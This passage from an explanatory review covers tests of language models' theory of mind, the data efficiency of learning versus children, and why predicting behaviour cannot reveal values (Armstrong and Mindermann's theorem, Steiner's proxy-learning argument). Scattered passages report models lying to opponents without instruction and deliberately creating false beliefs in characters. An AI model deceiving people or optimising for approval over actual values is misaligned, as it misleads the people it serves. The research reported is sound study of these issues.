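| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added after the paper's first release, almost always recognised that people like Mary didn't know about problems like the mould. But it wrongly predicted what the person would do in more than a third of the stories and misjudged whether the act was reasonable in 60%. So in at least 58% of the stories, it was right about what the person knew but wrong about whether they had acted reasonably.

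The models that scored 15% or 25% on the last question were consistently judging people as if those people had known what the reader knew, since guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4o made the same mistake in a story about Emily, who carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It predicted that her neighbour would call animal control on seeing the toolbox. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, because its reasoning started from the snake and left out the fact that the neighbour couldn't see it.

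When the prompt included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the person knew, its score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. The model had the relevant fact and could use it, but usually didn't until reminded. Asking it to think step by step raised its judgement score only to 39%. GPT-4o improved less with the reminder, reaching 42% on judgement, so failing to use the fact without a reminder was not its only problem.

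The judgement question is ambiguous, since someone might call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable and mean only that it turned out badly, without thinking that Mary knew about the mould. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and the scores drop there too.

The way people write may be part of the problem. Hu and colleagues point out that every detail of a scene seems relevant once someone has put it into words. A writer who mentions mould in the first sentence will probably have someone discover it later. A model that has learned this about stories may expect Mary to complain, although in a real shop she would pay and go home.

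The story's subject also made a large difference. When the story was about dubious healthcare products, models predicted behaviour nearly as well as they recognised ignorance, perhaps because developers train them to be careful with medical topics. A model with a general grasp of how ignorance affects behaviour should predict it as well in stories about crisps as in stories about medicines.

### When the model has to act

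In ordinary conversation, people have to consider what others believe without being asked about it. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a text game that comes closer to this. The model plays a character in a room where people put objects into containers, move them around, and come and go. At the end of each turn, one character has to name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. The model can tell someone what is there or ask someone, each for a half-point penalty, or it can do nothing. Telling a teammate who already knows wastes half a point, and telling an opponent the truth gives away a whole point.

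Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose an action without reasoning first, every model older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched people at working out what others knew, so size or training added an ability that the earlier models lacked. The comparison with people is rough because it involved ten participants recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment. Ackerman uses their results only to show that the game used in the test is clear and playable.

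All the models still failed in one situation unless they could reason first. If the model's character had left the room while others stayed behind, the object might have been moved since, and the right choice was to ask a teammate. Without reasoning, no model was noticeably better than chance at recognising that its information might be out of date. This may be because the model has to allow for an event that the text doesn't mention, whereas the other situations depend on events that the text describes. With time to reason, the best models were nearly perfect in every situation. They also lied to opponents when lying helped them, without being told to.

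Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to create beliefs in other characters without talking to them. For example, to make Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, the model has to bring him into the room, put the clock in the cupboard while he watches, send him out, and move the clock. The researchers set 120 such goals in each of five settings, including a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception.

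GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. But people's success depended less on the setting than any model's did. Moving the same puzzle from a hotel to a military base shouldn't matter to someone who understands it, so the models' greater sensitivity to setting suggests that familiar wording was still helping or hindering them. People completed the task by dragging pictures while the models used text, which makes the overall scores hard to compare but doesn't explain why a model's results varied between settings.

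Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into ordinary questions about a finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of causing a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of answering the matching questions correctly. They could not confirm a difference for GPT-5.

That seems to conflict with GPT-5's steep drop in the stories about Mary, but the instructions in Slater's task specified which beliefs the model had to produce, so it could hardly overlook them. The question about what Mary will do never mentions belief. GPT-5 appears to be good at using other people's beliefs when it has a reason to consider them, but much less reliable at noticing that they matter. A household robot would need to notice this for itself, since guests rarely say when their beliefs are relevant.

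It would also have to work out which details matter. The writer of a story has already picked out the mould and the closed can, but in a kitchen nobody has done so. *EgoNormia*, a 2025 benchmark of physical social norm understanding, uses first-person video instead of written stories. A model could have learned from its corpus that people don't reach across someone's plate and still fail such a test, either because it misread the scene or because it didn't recognise that the norm applied. Video tests therefore need a matching test in words. If a model answers correctly about a written description of the same scene but not about the video, missing knowledge of the norm is probably not the cause.

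### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal activity, as it processes a story, contains information about what a character believes. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jamali and others that tested this with stories designed for experiments recording single neurons in people. The study found that the models' internal activity differed depending on whether a character's belief was true or false. Representing only the facts of the story would not require this difference.

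Even so, the model might contain the information without using it to answer. The information might also reflect only the wording, since phrases like "leaves the room" often go with false beliefs. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the belief inside the model, as Kevin Meng's team did with the Eiffel Tower's location.

With Sam's bag, researchers could take the story in which she looks inside and sees popcorn, and replace the activity that seems to represent her belief with the activity from the story in which she reads only the label. If the model represents her belief separately from the facts, it should answer that she expects chocolate but that the bag contains popcorn. If both answers changed to chocolate, the researchers would only have made the model more likely to produce that word. The swap should also change the model's predictions of what she does, such as whether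 she offers the bag to a friend who hates chocolate. Mary's stories suggest that a model is most likely to fail at this last step.

Ackerman found indirect evidence of such a mechanism without examining the models' internals. He made some scenarios longer by adding irrelevant events, and others harder by having characters switch more often between knowing and not knowing where an object was. For models that answered without reasoning, the irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, but the extra switches made them worse at judging what others knew. We would expect this if the models were updating a record of each character's knowledge and sometimes making errors. If they were matching the scenario to familiar stories, the irrelevant events should have made them worse too.

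### Whether the mechanism matters

Some people think this evidence from inside the machine isn't needed. Kosinski argues that machines that behave as if they had theory of mind would matter even to people who deny that they have it, and he notes that Alan Turing considered the difference meaningless in practice.

Ullman thinks that how a system produces its answers matters, and that people already make this distinction in everyday life. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a recording set off by a motion detector. He cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. On this view, a false-belief task can be a good test for children but a poor one for language models, because children have read far less and researchers have other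 reasons to think that children reason about beliefs.

Hu and colleagues give a more practical reason to study the mechanism. Researchers can't test a model in every social situation, so they need some basis for predicting how it will behave in the ones they haven't tested. The model's method doesn't have to match a person's for this purpose. Psychologists disagree about whether people use something like a theory of other minds, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states more directly from visible cues. A model could use a method unlike any of these and still cope with new cases.

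This makes part of the disagreement testable. Suppose two models score equally on every published test, but researchers find a shared mechanism for beliefs in only one of them, and it affects that model's answers about popcorn, cats and mouldy crisps alike. They then give both models situations that have never been public. If the mechanism matters in practice, the model that has it should do better, and the other should get worse as the situations become less like anything in its corpus. If the two do equally well however strange the situations become, looking inside the models added nothing useful to the published scores.

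No such experiment would settle Block's point, because he could accept that two systems will always behave alike and still deny that both are intelligent. But a developer deciding whether to trust a model with a guest needs only a practical answer, and the evidence on that question from recent models is mixed. The effect of extra changes in Ackerman's game suggests that the models track beliefs. Their uneven results across Slater's settings suggest that they also rely on what is familiar, and a single model could easily do both.

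## How fast can a machine learn what takes people decades?

A host who has friends round once a week will see about 1,500 such evenings in thirty years. Before its release, a language model can read other people's descriptions of far more evenings than that. Whether it learns faster than the host depends on three things: how quickly each gets through data, how much each learns from a given amount of data (data efficiency), and how quickly the world produces new evidence about people, which a faster computer doesn't change.

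### A trillion words at reading speed

Developers typically train current models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 44 million words in a year, so one trillion would take about 23,000 years. Developers can train a model on its corpus in months because many chips process different passages at once.

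Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes a similar comparison with the board game Go. DeepMind had trained versions of its program AlphaGo for perhaps a year in total when it beat a champion who had been a professional since 1995. AlphaGo trained on human games and then played against itself, with the rules of Go determining who won. A language model can also invent a dinner and play every guest, but the guests will behave as the model already expects guests to behave. Sotala points out that it needs outside evidence to check whether those expectations are right.

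Fast reading also becomes less useful once the text repeats itself. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks. Reading 200 would not give her a superhuman understanding, because the other 180 would contain little she didn't already know. The same is presumably true of advice columns about rude guests. Fast reading therefore helps most with things that many people have written about, such as which behaviour Americans find rude on a bus.

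### A child's budget and a model's

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, which the reader above would finish in a little over two years. Language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much and still do worse than people on many tests. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the gap at 10,000 to 100,000 times. The ratio depends on the child's age and the size of the corpus. For example, a trillion words is 10,000 times as much as 100 million.

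This comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because a corpus covers tax law, organic chemistry and Persian manners as well as the language or two and local ways that a child learns from the words she hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, gives a better idea of how much a model can learn from a small amount of text. Researchers train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers' larger corpus includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles.

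*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these models did about as well on a grammar test as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). But on a test of commonsense and pragmatic knowledge, scores mostly stayed within a few points of 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Askari and colleagues had also found that models of this size fall well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation. Models seem able to learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but they seem to need far more text to learn about the world and other people.

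The table gives the best overall scores from 2025. These scores combine language tests with measures of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether readers slow down at words to which the model assigns a low probability.

| Training data | Best new entry | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| 100 million words | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| 100 million words, with feedback from a larger model | 37.6 | 37.3 |
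| 100 million words, half of them paired with images | 19.9 | 31.1 |

Ten times as much text made little difference to the best overall score, but it raised the best result on the language tests alone from 58.3 to 63.0. The best entry that learned from a larger model scored below the best text-only entries, and the best entry that used images scored well below its baseline.

### What the word count leaves out

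Those last results are surprising, because Frank's possible explanations for children's efficiency include seeing things and interacting with people. He suggests that children already have some concepts before they learn the words for them, that they connect words with what they perceive, and that they learn language by interacting with others. Much of what a child learns from this way adds very little to the number of words she hears. A two-year-old who hears "she's sad" can see who looks sad and feel how tightly that person hugs her. She can also drop a spoon to see who gets cross, or ask why Grandma is crying and get an answer about the thing she didn't understand.

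The BabyLM results are weak evidence against these explanations because the competition reproduced little of a childhood. In the winning entry with a teacher, a Llama model scored the smaller model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, which is closer to grading than to raising a child. The category with images received only one entry, and the organisers accept that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held models back. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes work for this year's competition, notes that the task does not require fully simulating a child.

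A model may also learn the same grammar in a different way from a child. Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first competition that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized corpus, but not yet through mechanisms that people could plausibly use. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes a version of GPT-2 that was restricted to imitate the limits on a child's mind and experience, but its language still wasn't childlike. So even a model that learned grammar from as many words as a child encounters might not learn the rest of what a child knows at the same rate.

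### Facts that few people mention

Each passage in a corpus changes a model's parameters only slightly, and later passages on other subjects change many of the same parameters again. The model will still retain a fact that recurs in thousands of passages, but it may retain almost nothing of one that appears in a single blog post. Lee writes that a model often needs to read thousands of documents on a topic to start understanding it. He doesn't cite a measurement for this, and the number must depend on the model, the topic and how many different ways people have described the topic.

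A model is also more likely to get a rare fact wrong the more often its training text mentions a competing common one. In the experiments in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the error rate rose by about the same amount each time the ratio of common to rare mentions doubled. If people write about the American way of refusing food eight times as often as another community's way, the error rate would rise by three of these steps, and at 1,024 times as often, it would rise by ten. This effect may be one reason models make societies look more alike than they are.

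A prompt avoids much of the problem. If someone includes "This guest hates a fuss" in a prompt, the model can use it straight away, after a single mention. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the information won't carry over to the next conversation unless someone supplies it again.

Models, however, need a lot of text before they can learn this quickly. The BabyLM organisers considered testing their models with prompts instead of further training, but found that models trained on so little data could not reliably learn from prompts. Charpentier and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which the parts of a network that make this possible developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more language than a child hears.

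A model can also learn the wrong thing quickly from a prompt. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, models followed a trivial feature of a user's choices more often than the value behind them.

### Learning values without doing harm on the way

If a robot learns someone's values by trial and error, some of the errors may hurt people. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a system would learn more safely if it represented similarities between actions the way people do. In their example, a robot that is penalised for stealing candy should conclude that similar actions are bad too, without trying each one.

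In their model, the learner predicts how people will rate a new action from the ratings of actions it has already tried, giving more weight to those it considers similar. In a simple case with two earlier actions, rated y₁ and y₂, the prediction is

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (σ² + d)

where c is the new action's similarity to each of the earlier ones, d is the similarity between those two, and σ² is the similarity of an action to itself. Suppose the robot received −40 for taking candy and −40 for taking a coin, where 0 is neutral, and that σ² is 1 and d is 0.6. If it regards taking a purse as very similar to both (c = 0.8), it will predict −40. If it sees little resemblance (c = 0.2), it will predict only −10, and might try taking a purse to see what happens.

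The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi after a ride. They asked 200 people to rate the actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty, and another 200 to judge how similar the actions were. They also collected similarity judgements from 20 language models and measured how well each model's judgements correlated with people's. The highest correlation, for GPT-4, was only 0.40.

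They then gave each model's similarity judgements to a simple learning program. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a score based on people's average rating of it. The researchers counted a choice as bad if people had rated it below 50 out of 100. The program practised on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without learning anything further.

Programs with more human-like similarities chose better among the unfamiliar actions on nine of the ten scales. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends so much on who is doing it. For morality, the correlation between how human-like a program's similarities were and how highly people rated its choices was 0.63.

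The evidence on harm during learning is weaker. Programs with more human-like similarities made slightly fewer bad choices on six scales, but slightly more on the other four, which included morality and compassion. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were ones people had rated just below 50, and that these programs made far fewer of the worst choices. That is reassuring, but the simple count of bad choices still does not support the claim for those four scales.

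A control experiment produced a much larger difference. While learning morality, a program that used people's similarity judgements made about 38 bad choices in 1,000 rounds, compared with 594 for one that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. So a learner needs some sensible idea of which actions are alike, but the experiment doesn't show how much it gains from bringing a fairly sensible idea closer to people's.

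The claim that human-like representations make learning faster, as well as safer, rests mainly on simulations. In these, the researchers calculated the similarities between actions from the same scores that the program had to learn, then corrupted some of those similarities. The program needed fewer rounds when they corrupted less, which is unsurprising because the uncorrupted similarities showed which actions had similar scores. With real ratings, every program got 1,000 rounds of feedback, which is more than most people would have the patience to give a robot. Because the number of rounds was fixed, the researchers could judge speed only indirectly, from the average rating of each program's choices along the way.

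Wynn and colleagues also had nine chatbots make the choices, with their earlier choices and scores listed in the prompt. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, and the worst averaged about three. How closely a chatbot's similarity judgments matched people's made little difference, because the chatbots had already learned which actions most people approve of. The scores were averages from 20 people, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a chatbot can learn one person's values. To measure that, researchers would need a person who disagrees with the majority.

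Later research has also looked for ways to adapt a model to one person quickly. *VISA* (2026) uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt from a few examples. It is designed to infer a person's values from implicit feedback, so the person doesn't have to state them.

### How little evidence could be enough

A perfect reasoner would need much less evidence than any of these systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "That Alien Message" imagines a world of very intelligent people who receive an extremely slow message from another universe. By thinking hard about every piece of it, they work out a great deal about the senders long before the senders expect them to. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

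The same reasoning applies to manners. Suppose a learner thinks there is an even chance that a society expects guests to refuse a first offer of food. If the custom exists, 90% of guests would refuse, and if it doesn't, 30% would (the figures are invented). Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of the custom by three, so after three different guests refuse, the odds are 27 to 1. A model that needs thousands of documents to learn the same custom uses them very inefficiently.

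However, the learner in this example already knew which customs were possible and how guests would behave under each. People spend much of their childhood acquiring that kind of background, and a model gets it from its corpus. The example shows how fast a machine can learn once it has the background, but not how much data it needs to acquire it.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that a learner can also discover things that the people who wrote its data never knew. For example, training a system to predict where the astronomer Tycho Brahe would next record the position of Mars would strengthen whatever parts of the system helped it work out how planets move, which Brahe himself never did. Similarly, a system that predicts diaries might come to recognise motives that the diarists missed. The site concedes that language models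 trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's laws, so good predictions don't guarantee that a model has found the underlying rule.

Manners also differ from planets because many of them are conventions that could easily have been otherwise. The politeness researchers in Sheffield could not have worked out from human nature alone that their Arabic-speaking colleagues accept the second offer of coffee and not the third. Someone had to see it happen or hear about it. Cheng and Cotterell's limit on what words alone can reveal applies however capable the reader is. Better data efficiency would help most where evidence exists but will always be scarce, as with the customs of a small community or the habits of one guest.

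### Waiting for people to act

Sotala draws on psychological research to divide expertise into two parts. Experts have a large store of patterns, so a firefighter can recognise a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. They also mentally simulate unfamiliar situations, for example by picturing how a rescue harness would pull on someone's body. People's simulations tend to be limited to about three causes and six steps. Sotala argues that a machine with a larger working memory could run much bigger simulations and find patterns that people miss.

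Experts need feedback to build these patterns, and in some professions they get too little. Sotala reproduces a list from 1992 in which the good performers include weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, and the bad ones include clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and people who select job applicants. Most on the second list judge people. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who hires staff may wait years to see how they turn out, and never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done.

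Sotala thinks a machine could get much of its feedback from records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. A machine could do the same with online arguments and videos of people talking. Pretraining is much like this. His prediction has held up well for shared norms, at least in the United States. He also expected machines to become much better at predicting individuals, but the results from digital twins suggest this is harder.

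Records also save a learner time. Much of what people learn slowly about each other takes so long because they have to live through it, but a machine can learn some of it from the accounts of people who already have. Reading about a thirty-year marriage, for example, takes only a few hours.

Lee argues that people can gain some knowledge only by trying things. He writes that it is easy to think of products customers might want, but the only way to find out whether they do is to build one and try to sell it. Sotala's paper gives a supporting example, in which an expert used three economic factors to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland would change after socialism. But unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said. He could have allowed for this caution in his next prediction, but only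 because he had now seen it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about superintelligence Lee was criticising, gave him a partial answer in an interview. Speaking about tiny machines, Bostrom suggested that a more intelligent designer would need less trial and error, because it could pick a design that would work despite the remaining uncertainty. The host does something similar when she brings out bread and cheese, which is suitable whether or not the guest is hungry, though she still has to wait to see whether he eats it.

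A company could learn some things about people faster by observing many of them at once. If its robots served dinner in a million homes, it could learn in one night how guests usually respond to a new way of offering food. It would still have to wait decades to learn whether children who grew up with such robots were glad they had.

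## Why does predicting people not reveal what they value?

A woman says at supper that she is on a diet, but when the host brings out a cake he baked, she eats a slice. A machine with data on her behavior at other suppers might have predicted this without being able to determine what she wanted.

When a guest on a diet eats cake, she may love cake more than she cares about the diet, her willpower may have failed, or she may have eaten it only to please the host. A household robot should respond differently in each case. If she loves cake, it should offer some next week. If her willpower failed, it should serve fruit and leave the cake in the kitchen. If she was being polite, it should make refusing easier, for example by putting the cake on a side table where nobody will notice who takes any.

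Watching her for longer would often help. If she also eats cake when she is alone, she probably isn't doing it for the host, and if she asks her flatmate to hide the biscuits, she probably has trouble resisting them. But these conclusions depend on assumptions about how people act on what they want. Nothing in her behaviour rules out that she loves biscuits and simply has a strange habit of asking people to hide them, though most people would dismiss that explanation as silly.

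### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. They assume the machine already knows the woman's policy π, the action she would take in every possible situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her.

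They then describe her with two functions. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her mistakes and weaknesses. Two people who value their diets equally, but differ in willpower, have the same R and different planners. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

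p(R) = π

The machine is given only π and has to infer both p and R. This is like trying to identify two numbers when told only that they add up to ten.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Even complete knowledge of the woman's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. She might love cake, hate it, or care only about the colour of the plates.

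Researchers already knew of two milder forms of this problem. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which action is best, so a machine's failure to detect such changes is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once the machine has observed someone acting perfectly in enough different environments. Uncertainty about the planner remains however many environments the machine observes, because π already specifies what the person does in all of them.

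It also prevents the machine from playing safe. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost of a policy by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy would. They apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy π that the machine itself might follow:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Bread and cheese was a safe choice for a guest who might have been either hungry or polite only because the host had already ruled out guests who would hate to be given food.

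Some compatible pairs are plainly absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three, which look like this for the woman at supper.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to eat it, as she wants everything she does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hated eating it, as she hates everything she does |
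| Ignores the reward and does what she does | 0 for everything | She didn't care either way |

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories in physics will always make the same predictions, a physicist can use either. But the choice between two reward functions matters to a robot deciding which dessert to serve, because both can predict that a person will eat the same slice of cake and still make opposite recommendations about what to serve.

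Plausible explanations can also conflict. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an observer presses a special button, and then switches to another. Suppose the woman declines cake until the host insists, and then eats it. Armstrong's three interpretations of the buttons apply here too. The host's insistence may have overridden what she wanted, freed her from a social duty to refuse, or changed what she would enjoy. A robot that assumed she refused only out of duty would press cake on her even if she meant her refusal, and would count it as a success when she ate. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly worry that a system that sees people buy a product because of manipulative advertising may conclude that they really like it.

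### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not rule out the absurd pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

Suppose that (p, R) is any pair compatible with the woman's behaviour. A program for the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to produce her policy. Her policy therefore can't be much more complex than the pair:

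K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of a few simple instructions. But each pair in the table can be built from her policy with similarly short instructions, such as "give 1 for whatever π does". So for each of them,

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c

Together these mean that any compatible pair, including the true one, can be at most about 2c simpler than the absurd ones, so we can never use Occam's razor to clearly reject the absurd ones.

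Favouring simplicity also does little to separate the true pair from its opposite. If (p, R) fits her behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), in which all her values are reversed and she plans so perversely that she still does the same things. This pair takes only two extra minus signs to write. One of the two might still be slightly simpler, and a slight difference can matter. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the true pair would be the simpler one.

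Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, so choosing the simplest pair would mean choosing a wrong one. The true pair, as they define it, has to fit people's own judgements about when someone is being irrational, and those judgements are detailed. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full description of a person's planner would have to specify how strongly this affects her, and why it seems to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. The judgements also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways in a 1984 study, and people have changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for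 getting from behaviour to values without agreeing on one.

The result depends partly on the programming language, because anyone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. For these languages, they find that other definitions of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the planner that ignores rewards among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but someone could replace them with a mixture, such as one that treats the woman as perfectly rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends.

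Looking inside someone's head might reveal more about what they value than looking for a shorter program. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only two particular cards would let Bob beat her, so he is unlikely to win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she has judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Opposite motives therefore lead to the same action, but someone who could see whether Alice was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner could tell which motive she had.

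That person would first have to know which part of her thinking was about Bob. In a program, a variable might be labelled "Bob's behaviour", but the label could be wrong, and brains have no labels. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a further function that turned it into beliefs, preferences and biases, and guessed that Armstrong would say no. Researchers who looked for beliefs about popcorn inside a language model would face a similar problem if they looked for its record of what Sam *wants*, because they would first have to decide what counts as wanting.

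### When a machine has the wrong idea of human error

In practice, researchers choose a planner and infer the reward function from that. Many assume that people are noisily rational, which means that people usually choose what they value most but make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. The probability of an action a is then proportional to the exponential of its value:

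P(a) ∝ exp(R(a))

Suppose the woman eats cake at eight suppers out of ten. She is four times as likely to eat it as to decline, so a machine using this formula will estimate that R(eat) exceeds R(decline) by ln 4, about 1.39. If she ate every slice through a failure of willpower, that estimate ranks her values backwards. Watching another hundred suppers would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, because the formula assumes that her mistakes are random, and hers all go in the same direction.

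*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers such errors along with the preferences. The model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is immediately available. In a common version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that arrives after d days feels worth r/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the cake is worth 5 to the woman, and declining it brings a benefit worth 10 when she weighs herself three days later. Ten days before the supper, the cake feels worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the benefit 10/14, or 0.71, so she sincerely plans to decline. When the cake is in front of her, it feels worth 5 and the benefit only 2.5, so she eats it.

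A machine with this model could use her earlier plan as evidence that she valued the diet. It could also consider whether she wrongly believed the cake was sugar-free. But the study sensibly assumes that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and the machine could not have derived that assumption from behaviour alone.

Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what kind they are. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are known to be wrong in most applications, but that researchers had done little work on the consequences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before a machine that relies on the model draws faulty conclusions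 about the person's rewards. It also analyses partial identifiability, where the data narrow down the possible reward functions without singling one out. That may be enough if all the remaining functions lead to the same choice.

These conditions specify which mistakes in the model would be harmless. But to check whether they hold for the woman at supper, a researcher would need to know how her behaviour differs from what the model would predict from her true values, and those values are what the machine is meant to find.

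An alternative is to have the machine learn the pattern of human error from data too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an attempt they call promising, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. This attempt avoids their theorem by assuming that people are not too far from rational, which excludes anyone who hates everything she does.

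### Regret, reasons and blame

Text seems to offer much more evidence of what people value than behaviour does. After supper, the woman might write to a friend, "I shouldn't have had that cake." A language model has read a great many such accounts of what people wanted, as well as descriptions of what they did.

Armstrong responds in the essay *Normative assumptions* that such accounts also need interpretation. He uses "normative assumption" to mean anything that favours one pair of planner and reward function over another that predicts the same behaviour. One example is the assumption that people mean it when they say they regret something. If we assume this, the woman's message suggests that her willpower failed. Otherwise, she may have enjoyed the cake and be saying what dieters usually say, or she may be writing to someone on the same diet who would be disappointed in her.

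The theorem already covers her messages, because it assumes that the machine knows everything she would do, including what she would write. A planner that makes her eat what she hates can also make her write the opposite of what she feels.

A developer might try to solve this by labelling examples of lies and half-truths and training a system to discount similar statements. Armstrong objects that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". The labellers have biases of their own, and if they are labelling other people's statements, their biases affect whom the system treats as honest.

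Armstrong uses a thought experiment to show how much people rely on assumptions of this kind. In an ordinary anchoring experiment, people offer more for a product after hearing an irrelevant high number. Suppose instead that they offer more because the seller complimented them in private, or that they change their offer because the seller complimented or insulted them while the whole world was watching. Armstrong would call the response to the number a bias and the response to the public compliment or insult perfectly rational, with the response to the private compliment somewhere in between. These judgments differ because people share a view of what ought to matter to them. Similarly, most people would call it a mistake if the woman took more cake because the plate was larger, but kindness if she took more because the host looked hopeful.

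A reader of the essay added that even the standard proofs of irrationality depend on a view about what people care about. People who keep trading in circles and losing money seem irrational, but they might enjoy trading. To call it a mistake, someone has to assume that people don't value trading for its own sake.

Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes another way a system can predict people well without learning what they value. Suppose people teach a machine what a strawberry is by showing it examples. The hypothesis that best predicts their examples is "things people would offer as examples of strawberries", which includes a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool them. Similarly, a system that learned about values from people's judgements might learn which evenings people would call good, rather than which evenings are good. Steiner expects this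 to cause trouble only when the machine is very capable and meets situations unlike those in its training. But it means that better prediction can take a system further from what its teachers intended.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about what a person values. People have no explicit ranking of everything that could happen, and what they judge to be good depends on the context, as does whether they would call some sand a heap. The woman may have loved the cake, regretted it and wanted to please the host all at once, without a settled view of which mattered most.

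### Learning the assumptions from other people

People still manage to interpret each other. They often agree about who was tempted and who was being polite, and the person they are describing often agrees too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

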